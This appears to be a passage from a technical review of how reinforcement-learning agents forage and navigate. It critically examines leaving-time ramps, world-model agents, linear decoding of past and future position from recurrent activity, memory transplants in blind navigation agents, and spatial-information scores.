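In several units, activity rose faster before early departures. In the unit shown in detail, the difference was significant for 19 consecutive steps, from step 5 to step 23 after entry. One of the network's principal components (the directions in which its activity varies most) showed a similar pattern for 15 steps and accounted for about 14% of the variation.

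Distance between patches affected the agent's activity only partly as it did the monkeys'. When patches were further apart, the agent's activity covered a wider range between entering and leaving a patch, as it would if the threshold for leaving had moved further away. The slope did not change significantly, whereas in monkeys it fell. Both the agent and the monkeys stayed longer before a long journey, but the recordings suggest they did so through different mechanisms.

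These results are suggestive, but I would hesitate to call the ramp a decision variable.

At step 20, where the unit's slope differed clearly between the groups, the correlation between slope and leaving group was −0.12, so the slope accounted for only about 1.4% of the variation. The principal component also fits the idea of a common threshold imperfectly. Its activity at the moment of exit differed significantly between most of the groups, but an accumulator with a fixed threshold should end at the same level every time. Wispinski and colleagues picked that component in an exploratory search because it resembled the monkey data, so the resemblance is less surprising.

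The task gives the agent little reason to accumulate evidence. Davidson and El Hady point out that when food arrives continuously, a forager can leave once its current reward rate falls to the average. It needs to accumulate evidence when food arrives in unpredictable lumps, because the reward at any one moment is then a poor guide to how much food is left. Wispinski and colleagues' agents received a smooth reward and could see its rate in the patch's colour.

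A ramp could also reflect movement. An agent that is about to leave early is probably closer to the edge of the patch or already turning towards the other one, so the activity of a unit that tracks position or heading would rise sooner on those visits. A reviewer of *Accumulation of neural state transitions in dorsomedial striatum predicts patch foraging decisions*, a study of foraging mice, raised a similar question about whether the signal relates to the timing of the decision to leave or to the start of the movement. In an artificial agent, researchers could compare visits with the same position and heading, or raise the activity to a later point on the ramp and check whether the agent leaves sooner.

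Wispinski and colleagues report that several other agents gave consistent results, but they show the dynamics of only one, and they state that the findings do not prove that either agents or animals use evidence accumulation. Leaving times would not settle this either, because quite different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, as Davidson and El Hady show. A forager that counts its food and leaves after a set amount will leave at the same moment as one whose decision variable climbs as the patch empties, provided that food is continuous, there is no noise and the forager knows the average reward rate. The two leave at different times when patches vary unpredictably. If a patch holds less food than usual, the first forager stays longer to reach its set amount, while the second leaves sooner.

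### Foragers with and without a world model

Wispinski and colleagues' agents were model-free. In *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (December 2025), Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues argue that the ability to predict the environment drives efficient leaving more than reward maximisation alone does. They compared DreamerV2, which learns a world model, with two model-free algorithms, PPO and R2D2, both with an LSTM.

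Their world was a two-dimensional grid with two patches 3, 5, 7 or 9 squares apart. The reward declined at the same rate as in the earlier study. Agents crossed one square per step, so travel was very short, and the optimal stays under the theorem were about 24, 30, 35 and 40 steps, respectively. Each algorithm trained for 1.5 million steps. R2D2 showed no sign of learning, so the researchers left it out of the tests. They ran the other two agents 25 times on each map, for 1,500 steps per run.

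The theorem's value fell within one quartile of DreamerV2's median stay on three of the four maps, but on none of them for PPO. PPO stayed longest on the map where it should have left soonest. It also wandered between patches, while DreamerV2 took fairly direct routes. DreamerV2 still tended to overstay on at least three maps. Discounting explains little of this, because with such short journeys it lengthens the best stay by only about one step.

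DreamerV2 learned this task better than PPO under these conditions, but that does not show that a forager needs a world model. Wispinski and colleagues' model-free agents came close to the discounted optimum after 120 million training steps, 80 times as many as Fonseca and colleagues allowed. Fonseca and colleagues also did not tune any algorithm's settings, and PPO can be sensitive to them. DreamerV2 makes more use of each step because it trains its policy on sequences that it generates with the world model. It is plausible that the world model sped up learning and that PPO had not finished learning when training ended. Training PPO for longer, with tuned settings, would test this.

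DreamerV2 uses imagined sequences to improve its policy during training, but when it acts, it draws actions from that policy without searching ahead. Good timing therefore doesn't show that it plans when deciding whether to leave. Fonseca and colleagues decoded its imagined futures into images, which showed the patch changing colour as it was depleted. This is evidence that the world model had learned to predict depletion, but they did not alter those predictions to see whether the agent's leaving times changed.

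The short distances may also have favoured DreamerV2. During training it imagined sequences of 15 steps, long enough to leave a patch and reach the next one on every map. A 58-step journey would not fit in one sequence, so the agent would have to rely on its value estimate for the reward at the end.

### Leaving times in ForageWorld

ForageWorld has no such clean optimum. The marginal value theorem can handle several types of patch, each with its own best length of stay, but it assumes that the forager always moves on to a fresh patch and that more food is always better. ForageWorld's patches refill slowly, so an agent may return to one that is still half empty, and the reward depends on whether the agent's food level is above 5, not on how much it eats. An agent with a food level of 8 gains no immediate reward from eating another cow, only a buffer against later hunger. Davidson and El Hady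 found that when extra food is worth less to a forager that already has plenty, a forager in a rich environment should stay in a patch longer than the theorem predicts, because it has less to gain by moving on.

The theorem's main qualitative prediction still makes sense, however, which is that an agent should stay longer when the next patch it knows is further away, other things being equal. Simmons-Edler and colleagues' log contains most of the data needed to check this. The analysis would relate the length of each visit to the distance of the nearest known alternative patch, holding hunger and the number of remaining cows constant. It would have to exclude time asleep and treat visits that end in a predator's approach separately, since those departures are not evidence of how the agent values the food.

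## Decoding past and future position from recurrent activity

Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained decoders on the GRU's 512 activations to recover the agent's past and future positions. A model of patch choices can show that an agent tends to return to places it visited recently, but not what it remembers about them. The decoders are the main evidence for their claim that the agents plan.

### One regression for each time offset

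The researchers ran trained agents in new arenas and recorded the hidden state $h_t$ and the agent's true position at every step. To build a decoder for 50 steps ahead, they paired each hidden state with the agent's position 50 steps later and fitted a linear function from one to the other:

$$\hat{Y}_{t+\Delta t} = A h_t + b$$

Here $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted pair of coordinates, $A$ is a 2 × 512 weight matrix, and $b$ adds a constant to each coordinate, giving 1,026 parameters in total. Each offset $\Delta t$ has its own fitted decoder, with negative offsets for the past.

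Ridge regression chooses $A$ and $b$ to minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left\lVert Y^{i}_{t+\Delta t} - (A h^{i}_t + b) \right\rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert A \rVert^2$$

The sum is the squared prediction error over $N$ recorded steps. The last term penalises large weights, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly. The penalty is needed because some units stay inactive for whole episodes. An inactive unit's weight has no effect on the fit, so ordinary regression cannot determine it. A nearly inactive unit can get a very large weight that only fits noise.

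Berg, a co-author of the ForageWorld paper, analysed an LSTM version of the agent in *Spatial Representation Learned in the Recurrent Memory of Artificial Neural Agents* (2025) and explains the choice of a simple linear decoder, ridge regression. A neural network would probably predict position better, but it would obscure which of the agent's units matter. Kernel methods compare every recorded state with every other, and their running time grows with the cube of the number of steps. For 50,000 steps, they require roughly 10,000 times as much computation as ridge regression. A linear decoder can, however, miss information that the network stores in a nonlinear form.

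### What the decoder predicts

Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe the decoder's target in two ways. In their methods, they call it the displacement between the current hidden state and the agent's position $\Delta t$ steps away, which sounds like the distance the agent covers in that time. In their results, they call it the agent's position relative to its starting point. If an agent is 30 cells to the right of its starting point and will be 35 cells to the right in 50 steps, the target is 5 under the first description and 35 under the second.

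The decoders almost certainly predicted position relative to the origin. The ForageWorld log stores this position as "Delta X & Y", which matches the symbols in the methods. Berg uses the same symbols for position relative to the origin and trains a separate decoder for displacement from the agent's current location.

The wording matters because an agent's current position already predicts fairly well where it will be relative to the origin a few steps later. To predict the agent's displacement from its current position, a decoder needs information about how the agent is going to move.

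### Stopping the decoder from telling the time

Researchers often train a decoder on a random three quarters of the data and test it on the rest. Berg first did this with a single episode. The decoder located the agent almost perfectly up to 10 time steps away and still did very well 1,000 steps into the future, which is implausible for an agent whose path depends on wandering cows and predators.

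Berg traced the result to how hidden states change over time. Consecutive states are very similar and states far apart in time differ, so each state roughly indicates when it occurred. With a random split, almost every test step has training steps just before and after it. The decoder can identify the time of a test step and interpolate between the positions at neighbouring training steps, even if the agent has no representation of its future position.

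Training one decoder on many episodes made it harder to infer position from the timestamp, because the same timestamp then corresponds to a different place in each arena. The error rose, but even with 30 episodes the decoder was still better than chance at 1,000 steps. Berg removed the remaining problem by training on the first 75% of each episode and testing on the last 25%. The error at long offsets then rose to chance level, about 10 cells.

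Simmons-Edler and colleagues use the same chronological split. This makes the test demanding, because the early part of an episode contains most of the exploratory loops and the last part consists mainly of trips between known patches. However, the decoder is tested in the same arenas it was trained in, which makes the test easier. If the hidden state retains some information about which arena the agent is in, the decoder could learn where the agent usually stays in each one. They varied the number of arenas to check that the decoders did not rely on such cues. Testing on arenas the decoder had never seen would be a more direct check.

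### The error and its baseline

The researchers measure accuracy by the root-mean-square error (RMSE), in cells:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left\lVert Y^i - \hat{Y}^i \right\rVert^2}$$

They compare it with a chance level called average displacement. They give no formula for this, but Berg describes it as the error of an agent that does not know where it is. For position relative to the origin, this is probably the agent's average distance from its starting point, which is the average error from always guessing that point. For displacement from the current location, Berg's baseline is the average distance the agent moves over the offset.

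The baseline for position, the average distance from the starting point, is slightly strict. RMSE gives extra weight to large errors, so a decoder that always guessed the starting point would score worse than the baseline. If the agent's positions formed a bell curve in both directions, that decoder's RMSE would be about 13% higher. But beating the baseline still requires only some information about position, not necessarily about future position.

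### What the decoders recovered

The decoders beat the baseline at estimating the agent's position relative to the origin up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and the future. In their post, Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe this as high accuracy, which is a stronger claim than their published result, because an error reliably below the baseline can still be many cells.

Decoding of egocentric position, by contrast, stayed at chance. Simmons-Edler and colleagues define this target loosely, once as relative to the agent's body orientation and elsewhere as relative to the agent. It probably corresponds to Berg's displacement target. Berg found that for most offsets the decoder's error stayed close to the average distance moved. The decoder did slightly better than this baseline for the last 20 steps, so the hidden state contains a little information about where the agent has just come from.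 Berg found no similar improvement for the next 20 steps.

Accuracy for origin-relative position rose over training. Simmons-Edler and colleagues used only steps 1,000 to 6,000 in each arena to compare agents with very different lifespans. Berg made a similar comparison using episodes longer than 6,000 steps, which are unusually long for agents early in training. One would expect this rise whether or not the agents learn to plan, because training penalises position error throughout.

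A single decoder also worked across many arenas for the same agent. Simmons-Edler and colleagues attribute this to the constant size and orientation of the grid, which they compare to the polarised light or magnetic fields that insects use as a compass. A simpler reason is that the agent's own position layer must output position in every arena using one set of weights, so training favours a network that represents position the same way in all of them.

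### Pruned networks and separate units

Simmons-Edler and colleagues also trained agents in which they removed the 90% of connections with the smallest weights. They chose this figure because estimates of sparsity in animal brains range from 70% to 94%. Decoding was moderately better in the pruned networks than in the full ones.

They conclude that sparse networks encode information more efficiently. That may be right, but the pruned agents survived only about as well as the unpruned ones, despite the better decoding. Pruning may simply make decoding easier. If it leaves fewer units active, the regression has fewer irrelevant inputs from which to fit noise.

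Berg's results suggest that few units are needed. Berg measured each unit's contribution to the horizontal coordinate as its decoder weight multiplied by how much its activity varies:

$$\text{contribution}_i = |A_{1i}|\,\sigma_i$$

The variation matters because a large weight on a unit that hardly changes has little effect on the prediction. In the pruned agent, decoding from the 50 units with the largest contributions to the two coordinates was nearly as accurate as decoding from all 512, while decoding from the 50 with the smallest was no better than chance. Berg calls this a lesion analysis, but it removed units only from the decoder's input, so it does not show what the agent would do without them.

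Evidence conflicts on whether different units represent past and future positions. Simmons-Edler and colleagues compared decoder weights at offsets of 20 and 50 steps. The units contributing to past and future decoding were the same at the shorter offset but overlapped less at the longer one, and the separation was clearer in pruned networks. Berg found more overlap in the pruned network than in the full one. The two analyses used different recurrent units, which may explain the disagreement. Decoder weights are also a poor basis for the comparison, because ridge regression can shift weight between two units that carry nearly the same signal with little effect on the predictions. A better test would be to fit a decoder for future position on the units selected for past position and measure how much accuracy it loses.

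### Predicting the future without a plan

Position changes slowly, so an agent's present position says something about its future position even if the agent has no plan. The following illustration uses made-up numbers in one dimension. Suppose that the agent's positions are centred on its starting point with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 20 cells, and that its position now and its position 50 steps later have a correlation $\rho$ of 0.6. A decoder predicts the later position by multiplying the present one, $p$, by some factor $c$. Its mean squared error is

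$$E\left[(p_{\text{later}} - c\,p)^2\right] = \sigma^2\,(1 - 2c\rho + c^2)$$

The square root of this gives the error in cells:

| Prediction | Factor $c$ | Error in cells |
|---|---|---|
| The agent will be at its starting point | 0 | 20.0 |
| The agent will not move | 1 | 17.9 |
| The agent will drift back towards its starting point | 0.6 | 16.0 |

No factor $c$ gives a better prediction than the last one, and ridge regression will find something close to it because it can scale the position signal in the hidden state by any amount. For an agent 30 cells to the right of the starting point, it predicts a position 18 cells to the right. This works for any agent wandering in an enclosed space, since one far out on one side has more room to move back than to go further. The decoder beats the baseline of 20 by a fifth using only the agent's current position.

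With the best factor, $c = \rho$, the error is $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. This is below $\sigma$ whenever $\rho$ is nonzero, so the decoder will beat the baseline for as long as the agent's future position is correlated with its present one. If the correlation in the illustration fell by the same proportion every 50 steps, it would be 0.36 after 100 steps and 0.13 after 200, giving errors of 18.7 and 19.8 cells. This rise in error would show how quickly the agent moves around, but a researcher could mistake it for evidence that the agent predicts its position about 100 steps ahead.

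Sleep strengthens this effect because a sleeping agent stays where it is. During a long sleep, a decoder that recovers the agent's present position also recovers its position many steps later.

Two features of the actual results fit this explanation. First, decoding succeeds over a similar range for past and future positions, as expected if the decoder relied on present position, which is equally correlated with both. Second, decoding of displacement, which requires information about movement, is close to chance. In the illustration, assuming that the agent does not move gives a baseline displacement error of 17.9 cells, and using present position reduces the error only to 16.0. Displacement is therefore much harder to decode than position without information about where the agent is going.

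The failure to decode future position is weaker evidence against planning than it looks. The agent's next action depends directly on the hidden state, so the state must contain some information about the next step whether or not the agent plans. If a linear decoder finds almost none of this information, it may also be too insensitive to detect longer plans.

### Removing the auxiliary position loss

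When Simmons-Edler and colleagues removed the auxiliary position loss, decoding of both past and future positions fell to chance. Berg likewise found that the LSTM agent did not learn an accurate representation of position without the loss.

The network therefore developed its position code because the researchers trained it to, not because of reward. Simmons-Edler and colleagues accept this when they attribute the lower performance of agents without the loss to those agents' inability to encode position through the PPO objective alone. The loss may also explain why the decoding results favoured a coordinate frame centred on the starting point, since it specifies that frame. An agent trained to report its distance and direction from the nearest lake might well have used a different one.

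Removing the loss also made future position impossible to decode, even though the loss does not involve future positions. This would be expected if the decoders relied on the code for the current position to predict future ones. The agent could still have a plan, however. It might intend to walk 20 cells north, but a decoder could not convert that into a position relative to the origin without information about the agent's current position.

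It is less clear what the position code does for the agent. The paper reports that movement patterns changed little without the position loss, which conflicts with other accounts from the same team. Badman and colleagues say that agents trained with the loss explored more of the environment, and Berg found that they ranged further from the starting point. Those results may come from an earlier version of the agent, since Berg's agent had an LSTM, a smaller field of view and four times the weight on the position loss.

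If the paper's account is right, agents without a decodable position code still make exploratory loops and return to patches. Either they navigate in some other way, such as following terrain or remembering the direction of a patch, or they track position in a form that a linear decoder cannot detect. Berg suggests trying nonlinear decoders, which could help distinguish these possibilities.

Agents trained without the loss performed worse in large arenas, which is the best evidence that the position code is useful. Patches are further apart in these arenas, so remembering where they lie relative to a fixed point should matter more. However, the loss also gives the GRU an informative training signal at every step, which might improve its memory in general. Researchers could test this by training agents to report something else they have to keep track of, such as the number of steps since they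 last slept. If that helped just as much, the benefit would not come from knowing position.

### How far the planning claim holds

Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that their agents show planning-like behaviour purely through emergent dynamics, without an explicit world model. They go further in their post, where they call the decoding of future position a strong indicator of planning and say that agents plan returns to patches up to hundreds of steps ahead. The decoders lose their advantage after 50 to 100 steps, so they cannot support the claim that agents plan hundreds of steps ahead.

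Part of the argument is sound. The agents were model-free, and no training objective involved predicting future positions. If the hidden state held information about future positions beyond what the present situation implies, that information would have emerged from training on reward and present position. This would be an interesting finding even though the agents were trained to encode their present position. The agents also travel directly between patches that are out of view, so they may well hold their destination in memory, which would make their position 50 steps later easier to predict.

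But the published comparison does not establish that the extra information exists, because the baseline ignores the agent's present position. Even if the information did exist, a remembered destination would not be planning as defined earlier, because an agent could store "go to the northern patch" and follow it without comparing it with other destinations. To establish planning, researchers would also have to show that the agent considers alternatives and that changing the decoded plan changes what the agent does.

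### Controls that would separate memory from foresight

The most useful control would be to train the same kind of decoder on the agent's present position, heading and current observation, without the hidden state. Heading matters because an agent walking north will probably be further north in 10 steps. The observation matters because an agent usually approaches a cow it can see and avoids an obstacle. If these inputs explained 45% of the variance in future position in the illustration above, the error would be $20\sqrt{0.55} = 14.8$ cells. A decoder trained on the hidden state would then need an error below 14.8 cells, rather than 20, to show that the hidden state contains information about future position beyond what these inputs provide.

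Researchers could make a simpler comparison using the coordinates the agent reports, which are already in the log. If a decoder given only those two numbers predicted future position as well as one given all 512 activations, the rest of the hidden state would add nothing a linear decoder could use.

Decoding from an untrained network would show how much the decoder can extract without any learning by the agent. A random recurrent network can preserve a surprising amount of its input history, as with the bandit players of Mikulik and colleagues. The untrained network should receive the observations recorded from a trained agent. If it controlled its own agent instead, that agent would move differently, which alone might make its future positions easier or harder to predict.

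The analysis should also exclude sleep and look closely at turning points. While an agent walks in a straight line, its heading predicts its path. Just before it turns towards a patch it cannot see, its heading points the wrong way, so a decoder that still predicts the later position must be using information other than heading.

### Whether recurrent networks struggle to learn position from reward

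The ForageWorld agents may have failed to develop a position code from reward because they did not need one, or because ordinary recurrent units have trouble learning one. *Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory for Long-Range Mapless Navigation via End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Frivik and colleagues, 2025) offers evidence for this kind of difficulty.

The first experiment was a memory test without reward. A simulated robot moved at random through three-dimensional space and observed landmarks. At each step, the network received the landmarks' coordinates relative to the robot, a yes-or-no label for each landmark, and an exact description of how the robot had just moved. At the end, the network had to recall the labels in order and give every landmark's position relative to the robot's final location and orientation.

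LSTM and GRU networks recalled all the labels correctly but made large position errors, particularly for landmarks seen early on. S4 and Mamba, two newer designs known for their long memories, made even larger position errors. So a network that remembers a sequence for a long time can't necessarily keep a map up to date as its viewpoint changes.

When a robot turns, the new coordinates of each landmark depend on the old coordinates multiplied by numbers that depend on the turn. For example, a landmark 3 metres ahead of the robot is 3 metres to its right after a quarter-turn to the left. An ordinary recurrent unit mainly adds its input to its memory. Its gates can multiply a stored value, but only by a factor between 0 and 1, so they cannot reverse its sign. Yang and colleagues therefore added a multiplication to the candidate value that the unit computes at each step:

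$$s_t = W_s x_t + b_s, \qquad g_t = \tanh\left(s_t \odot (W_x x_t + W_h h_{t-1} + b)\right)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input and $g_t$ is the candidate. The new term $s_t$ lets the current movement rescale or reverse what comes from memory. With this change, called a spatially-enhanced recurrent unit (SRU), the position errors became small for both early and late landmarks, and the networks still recalled the labels perfectly.

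They then trained robots with PPO to reach a goal using a single forward-facing depth camera. This table shows the percentage of successful trips in new environments:

| Environment | GRU | SRU version of GRU | LSTM | SRU version of LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 68.1 | 73.1 | 70.3 | 75.9 |
| Pillars | 73.6 | 78.8 | 78.2 | 76.7 |
| Stairs | 35.7 | 74.1 | 33.1 | 79.3 |
| Pits | 66.7 | 74.8 | 72.7 | 74.1 |
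| Overall | 61.0 | 75.2 | 63.5 | 76.5 |

A further change to the LSTM's gates raised the overall figure to 78.9%. Most of the improvement came from the stairs, where success more than doubled. In the other three environments, the SRU version of the LSTM gained less than 2 percentage points on average and did slightly worse among pillars. These figures cover only the best trained model of each type, so they are weak evidence of how reliably each design learns.

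How the networks learned may be more relevant to ForageWorld than their final scores. In the memory test, they learned to remember spatial information much more slowly than the order of events. Yang and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning can therefore settle early on strategies that use only the easier kind of memory, and they added techniques to prevent this, such as training two policies that learn from each other. A ForageWorld agent could similarly get stuck relying on short-term memory and familiar terrain to survive before it has learned to track its position.

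However, the comparison with ForageWorld is loose. The robots turned as they moved, whereas the ForageWorld view always has the same orientation. A ForageWorld agent that steps right only has to add 1 to its horizontal position, which should be much easier for a standard GRU than a rotation. The robots also received the position of their goal at every step, so they needed memory for obstacles and dead ends, not for their own location. In one respect the ForageWorld agent's task is harder, because it receives no direct input about how it has just moved.

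Training on reward alone can also make position decodable in some settings. Yang and colleagues note that earlier researchers decoded spatial information from the memories of navigating agents that sensed their surroundings only by touch, although they doubt that this extends to rich visual input. Researchers could test this in ForageWorld by training agents without the position loss but with their last action as an input, and comparing standard GRUs with SRUs. If position became decodable and survival in large arenas improved, the original agents probably failed because the position code was hard to learn. If survival improved but position remained undecodable, even with nonlinear decoders, the agents would have found another way to navigate.

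## Maps and place-like units in navigation agents

ForageWorld agents developed a decodable code for position only when an extra training loss required it. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) seemed to find the opposite in an earlier study, *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*. They trained blind agents to navigate houses and concluded that reward alone had led the agents to build maps. Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in the agents' inputs.

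### Finding a goal without sight

Each episode places the agent in a virtual copy of a real house and gives it a goal as coordinates, such as 5 metres north and 2 metres west of its starting point. The agent can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. It succeeds if it stops within 20 centimetres of the goal in at most 2,000 steps. At every step it receives the goal's coordinates, its own position and heading relative to the start, a signal indicating whether it is near the goal, and its last action. It has no camera or sense of touch, so it can detect a wall only when a forward move takes it less far than expected.

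The network is an LSTM with three layers of 512 units. Each layer has a hidden state and a cell state, which gives 3,072 numbers across the network. Wijmans and colleagues trained it for about 2 billion steps with a version of PPO that runs on many processors. The agent earned reward for reducing its walking distance to the goal, with a bonus for arriving. The simulator measures that distance around the walls, so the reward depends on the layout of the house even though the agent cannot see the layout. They then tested the agent in 18 houses it had never visited, where it received no reward.

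The agent reached the goal in 95.1% of these tests. To measure how direct its routes were, Wijmans and colleagues used success weighted by path length (SPL):

$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,\frac{d_i}{\max(d_i,\ l_i)}$$

Here $S_i$ is 1 if trip $i$ succeeded and 0 if it failed, $d_i$ is the length of the shortest route, and $l_i$ is the distance the agent travelled. A successful 16-metre trip scores 62.5% if the shortest route was 10 metres. The blind agents averaged 62.9%. A simple "bug" algorithm, which heads straight for the goal and follows any wall it hits until it gets round, scored only 46.0%, even when the researchers supplied the direction to turn at each wall. An agent with a depth camera, trained on a larger set of houses, scored 83.0%.

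The blind agents also follow walls and spend most of each episode close to one. They do this because the houses are unfamiliar. When Wijmans and colleagues trained an agent in a single house with fixed coordinates, it learned nearly perfect routes and did not follow walls, but it never reached the goal in a new house.

### Collisions and long memories

A linear classifier trained on the 3,072 numbers detected with 98% accuracy whether the agent's last action had ended in a collision. With only the ten most useful units, accuracy was still 96%. When the researchers plotted the activity of those ten units in two dimensions, it formed one cluster for collisions, one for successful forward moves and two for turns.

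Wijmans and colleagues compare these accuracies with the 50% expected from random guessing, which is too low a baseline if collisions are rare. If an agent collided on one step in ten, a classifier that always predicted "no collision" would be 90% accurate. The separate clusters are better evidence that the network detects collisions. But detecting a collision requires little memory, because the network only has to compare its current position with the previous one. Silencing the ten units would show whether wall-following depends on them.

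To find out how much memory the agent needs, the researchers reset the LSTM to zero before each action and fed it only the last $k$ observations. With $k = 1$, the agent almost never reached the goal. Performance improved until $k$ reached about 1,000 observations, during which the agent travels 89 metres on average. This method is similar to the memory-erasing test suggested earlier for ForageWorld.

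Shortening an agent's history in this test may hurt performance for reasons other than lost information, because the network's input then resembles an episode that began $k$ steps ago in an unusual place. Wijmans and colleagues therefore also trained agents with a fixed memory length from the start. These agents did better than the truncated ones, but even with a memory of 256 steps, the longest that was practical to train, they did worse than an agent with unlimited memory.

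### Transplanting a memory

To test whether the information in an agent's memory is useful for navigation, Wijmans and colleagues gave that memory to another agent:

1. The first agent travels from a start S to a goal T in a new house.
2. The researchers copy its final hidden and cell states.
3. A second agent of the same design begins at S with these states as its initial memory and travels to T.

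The second agent has its own weights, which the researchers trained for this task. No training signal passes back to the first agent, so it never learns to store information for the second.

There were two controls. In one, the second agent started with an empty memory, which shows how well it navigates with no information about the house. In the other, it received the final state of an untrained LSTM with random weights that had received the same inputs along the same path. This shows whether any recurrent network that follows the path ends up with a useful record of it.

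| Navigator | Initial memory | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | Empty | 62.9% |
| Second agent | Empty, or from an untrained network | About 72% |
| Second agent | From the trained first agent | 85.0% |

The headline comparison, from 62.9% for the first agent to 85.0% for the second, overstates the value of the transplanted memory, because the second agent scored about 72% even with an empty memory. Part of the gap between 62.9% and 72% arises because the researchers left the 5% of trips on which the first agent failed out of the second agent's test. Leaving them out would raise the first agent's own score to about 66%. A fairer estimate of the memory's contribution is the difference between 72% and 85%, or 13 percentage points, which is still a large effect.

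The untrained control matters because random networks can retain a lot of information, as in the bandit experiments of Mikulik and colleagues. Here, however, the untrained network's memory was no more useful than an empty one, so the network evidently learned what to keep during training. The results probably differ because the bandit problems lasted 20 trials, whereas these trips can last hundreds of steps, long enough for a random LSTM to lose its early inputs.

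The second agent improved mainly by skipping the first one's detours. The researchers measured this by comparing how far each path strays from the other. The score was 0.52 with the transplanted memory, 0.21 with an empty memory and 0.23 with the untrained network's memory. The researchers also report that the second agent crossed ground the first had never covered. On the first agent's less efficient trips, however, the second agent was on average only 0.32 metres from the nearest point on the first path, little more than one forward step. A second agent with an empty memory would also stray somewhat, so its distance would be a useful comparison.

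The transplant helped equally when the second agent had to travel from T back to S, so the memory cannot be just a sequence of actions to repeat. It could still be a short list of positions along the route with the loops removed, which would work in both directions but contain much less information than a floor plan. Wijmans and colleagues use "map" for any spatial representation that supports behaviour such as taking shortcuts. They acknowledge that their evidence does not fully meet the stricter definition of a cognitive map used in hippocampus research.

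### Floor plans and forgotten detours

The researchers also tried to draw the house from the agent's memory. They trained a nonlinear decoder to turn the final state into a plan of open and blocked space, limited to areas within 2.5 metres of where the agent had been, and tested it on new houses. They scored each plan by its overlap with the true one, called intersection over union:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

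The overlap between the predicted area $A$ and the true area $B$ is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. Two areas of equal size that share half their cells have an overlap of 33%. Plans decoded from the trained agent's memory had an average overlap of 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for the untrained network.

Some of the detail in these plans comes from what the decoder has learned about houses. After an agent had followed one wall, the decoder often drew another parallel to it, as in a corridor. Wijmans and colleagues accept that the memory is necessary for such predictions but not sufficient. A further control would train the same decoder on the agent's list of past positions. The agent walks only through open space, so its path alone would yield a rough plan. The decoder would have to produce a better plan from the memory to show that the memory also stores where the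 walls are.

The agent's memory records some parts of the path better than others. Wijmans and colleagues labelled 216 trips by hand and found that 62% included at least one detour that looped back on itself. The average detour lasted 101 steps. Decoders for the agent's past positions were less accurate for steps in a detour. The researchers conclude that the agent forgets detours because they don't help it reach the goal. This seems plausible, although a decoder trained mostly on ordinary stretches of path may be less accurate on loops. The transplant doesn't show which explanation is right, because an agent that remembered a dead end would avoid it too.

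Decoders using the agent's memory recovered its past positions much more accurately than its future ones. The average error was 1.0 metre for the agent's position 100 steps earlier, relative to its current position, compared with 3.2 metres for a decoder given the memory of an unrelated trip. The decoder also beat this baseline for positions 10 steps ahead, but further ahead its error in metres was no better than chance. The largest errors came when the agent was about to turn back, which makes sense because it would not have headed for a dead end if it had known one was there.

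The researchers found no clear evidence of a map in sighted agents. When the decoder used the memory of an agent with a depth camera, it achieved an overlap of 40.1%, slightly worse than the 42.9% from an untrained network. On another measure, which gives open and blocked space equal weight, the trained agent scored 61.8% and the untrained network 53.1%. The researchers could not usefully repeat the transplant with sighted agents, which already take nearly optimal routes and so have little room to improve. Wijmans and colleagues suspect that networks learn to build maps only when a task has no easier solution. An agent that can see the next doorway may need to remember only a rough order of rooms.

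### Position as an input

In the study by Wijmans and colleagues, the simulator adds up each agent's movements and gives the network the total, so the network always has the agent's exact position relative to its starting point. The agent therefore doesn't need path integration, although Wijmans and colleagues describe it as sensing only its own movement. It does have to learn to remember where it was earlier and what it ran into there.

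A ForageWorld agent must work out its own position before it can store coordinates, such as those of a food patch 20 cells east of the start. The two studies are therefore compatible. Reward was enough to teach a network to store spatial information when the simulator supplied position, but not enough to produce a position code that a linear decoder could find in ForageWorld, where the network had to compute position itself.

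Other differences may also contribute. The blind agents receive their goal as coordinates, so a coordinate frame is immediately useful to them, while ForageWorld's reward is not defined in terms of one. ForageWorld agents can also see, and the evidence for maps in sighted agents was mixed even when they had access to their position.

A further experiment suggests that agents can learn path integration over short distances from reward. Wijmans and colleagues repeated the transplant without giving the second agent its position or heading, so it could use only the transplanted memory and its own last action. With an added reward for turning in the right direction, it often completed trips of up to 5 metres. To do this, it had to keep track of its own movements, including moves that a wall had blocked.

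Researchers could test the explanation by giving ForageWorld agents their position as an input and training them without the position loss. If the agents developed a decodable record of where food patches lie, then the obstacle was having to compute position. If they did not, they more likely lack such a record because they can see, or because they can forage well enough without coordinates.

### Firing maps and spatial information

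Tuning analysis is done on one unit at a time, unlike decoding, which uses many units at once. To see how a unit responds to position, the analyst divides the arena into small areas, or bins, and averages the unit's activity over the steps the agent spent in each one. The result is a firing map, or rate map.

A spatial information score summarises the map in one number. Let $p_i$ be the fraction of steps that the agent spends in bin $i$, $\lambda_i$ the unit's average activity there, and $\lambda$ its average activity overall. The information per step, in bits, is

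$$I = \sum_i p_i\,\lambda_i \log_2\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda}$$

Suppose that an agent divides its time equally among four bins:

| Activity in the four bins | Average | Bits per step | Bits per unit of activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

A unit that is active in one place scores highest, and one that is equally active everywhere scores zero. The last row has the same pattern as the first but twice the activity, so its score per step doubles. Dividing by the average activity, as in the last column, removes this effect.

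The formula assumes that activity is never negative, which is true of a neuron's firing rate but not of a GRU or LSTM unit, whose output lies between −1 and 1. An analyst has to shift or clip the activity first, and the method affects the score. A unit can also appear to encode location when it responds to something else. For example, if a ForageWorld agent always sleeps in the same corner, a unit that responds to sleep will appear to have a place field there.

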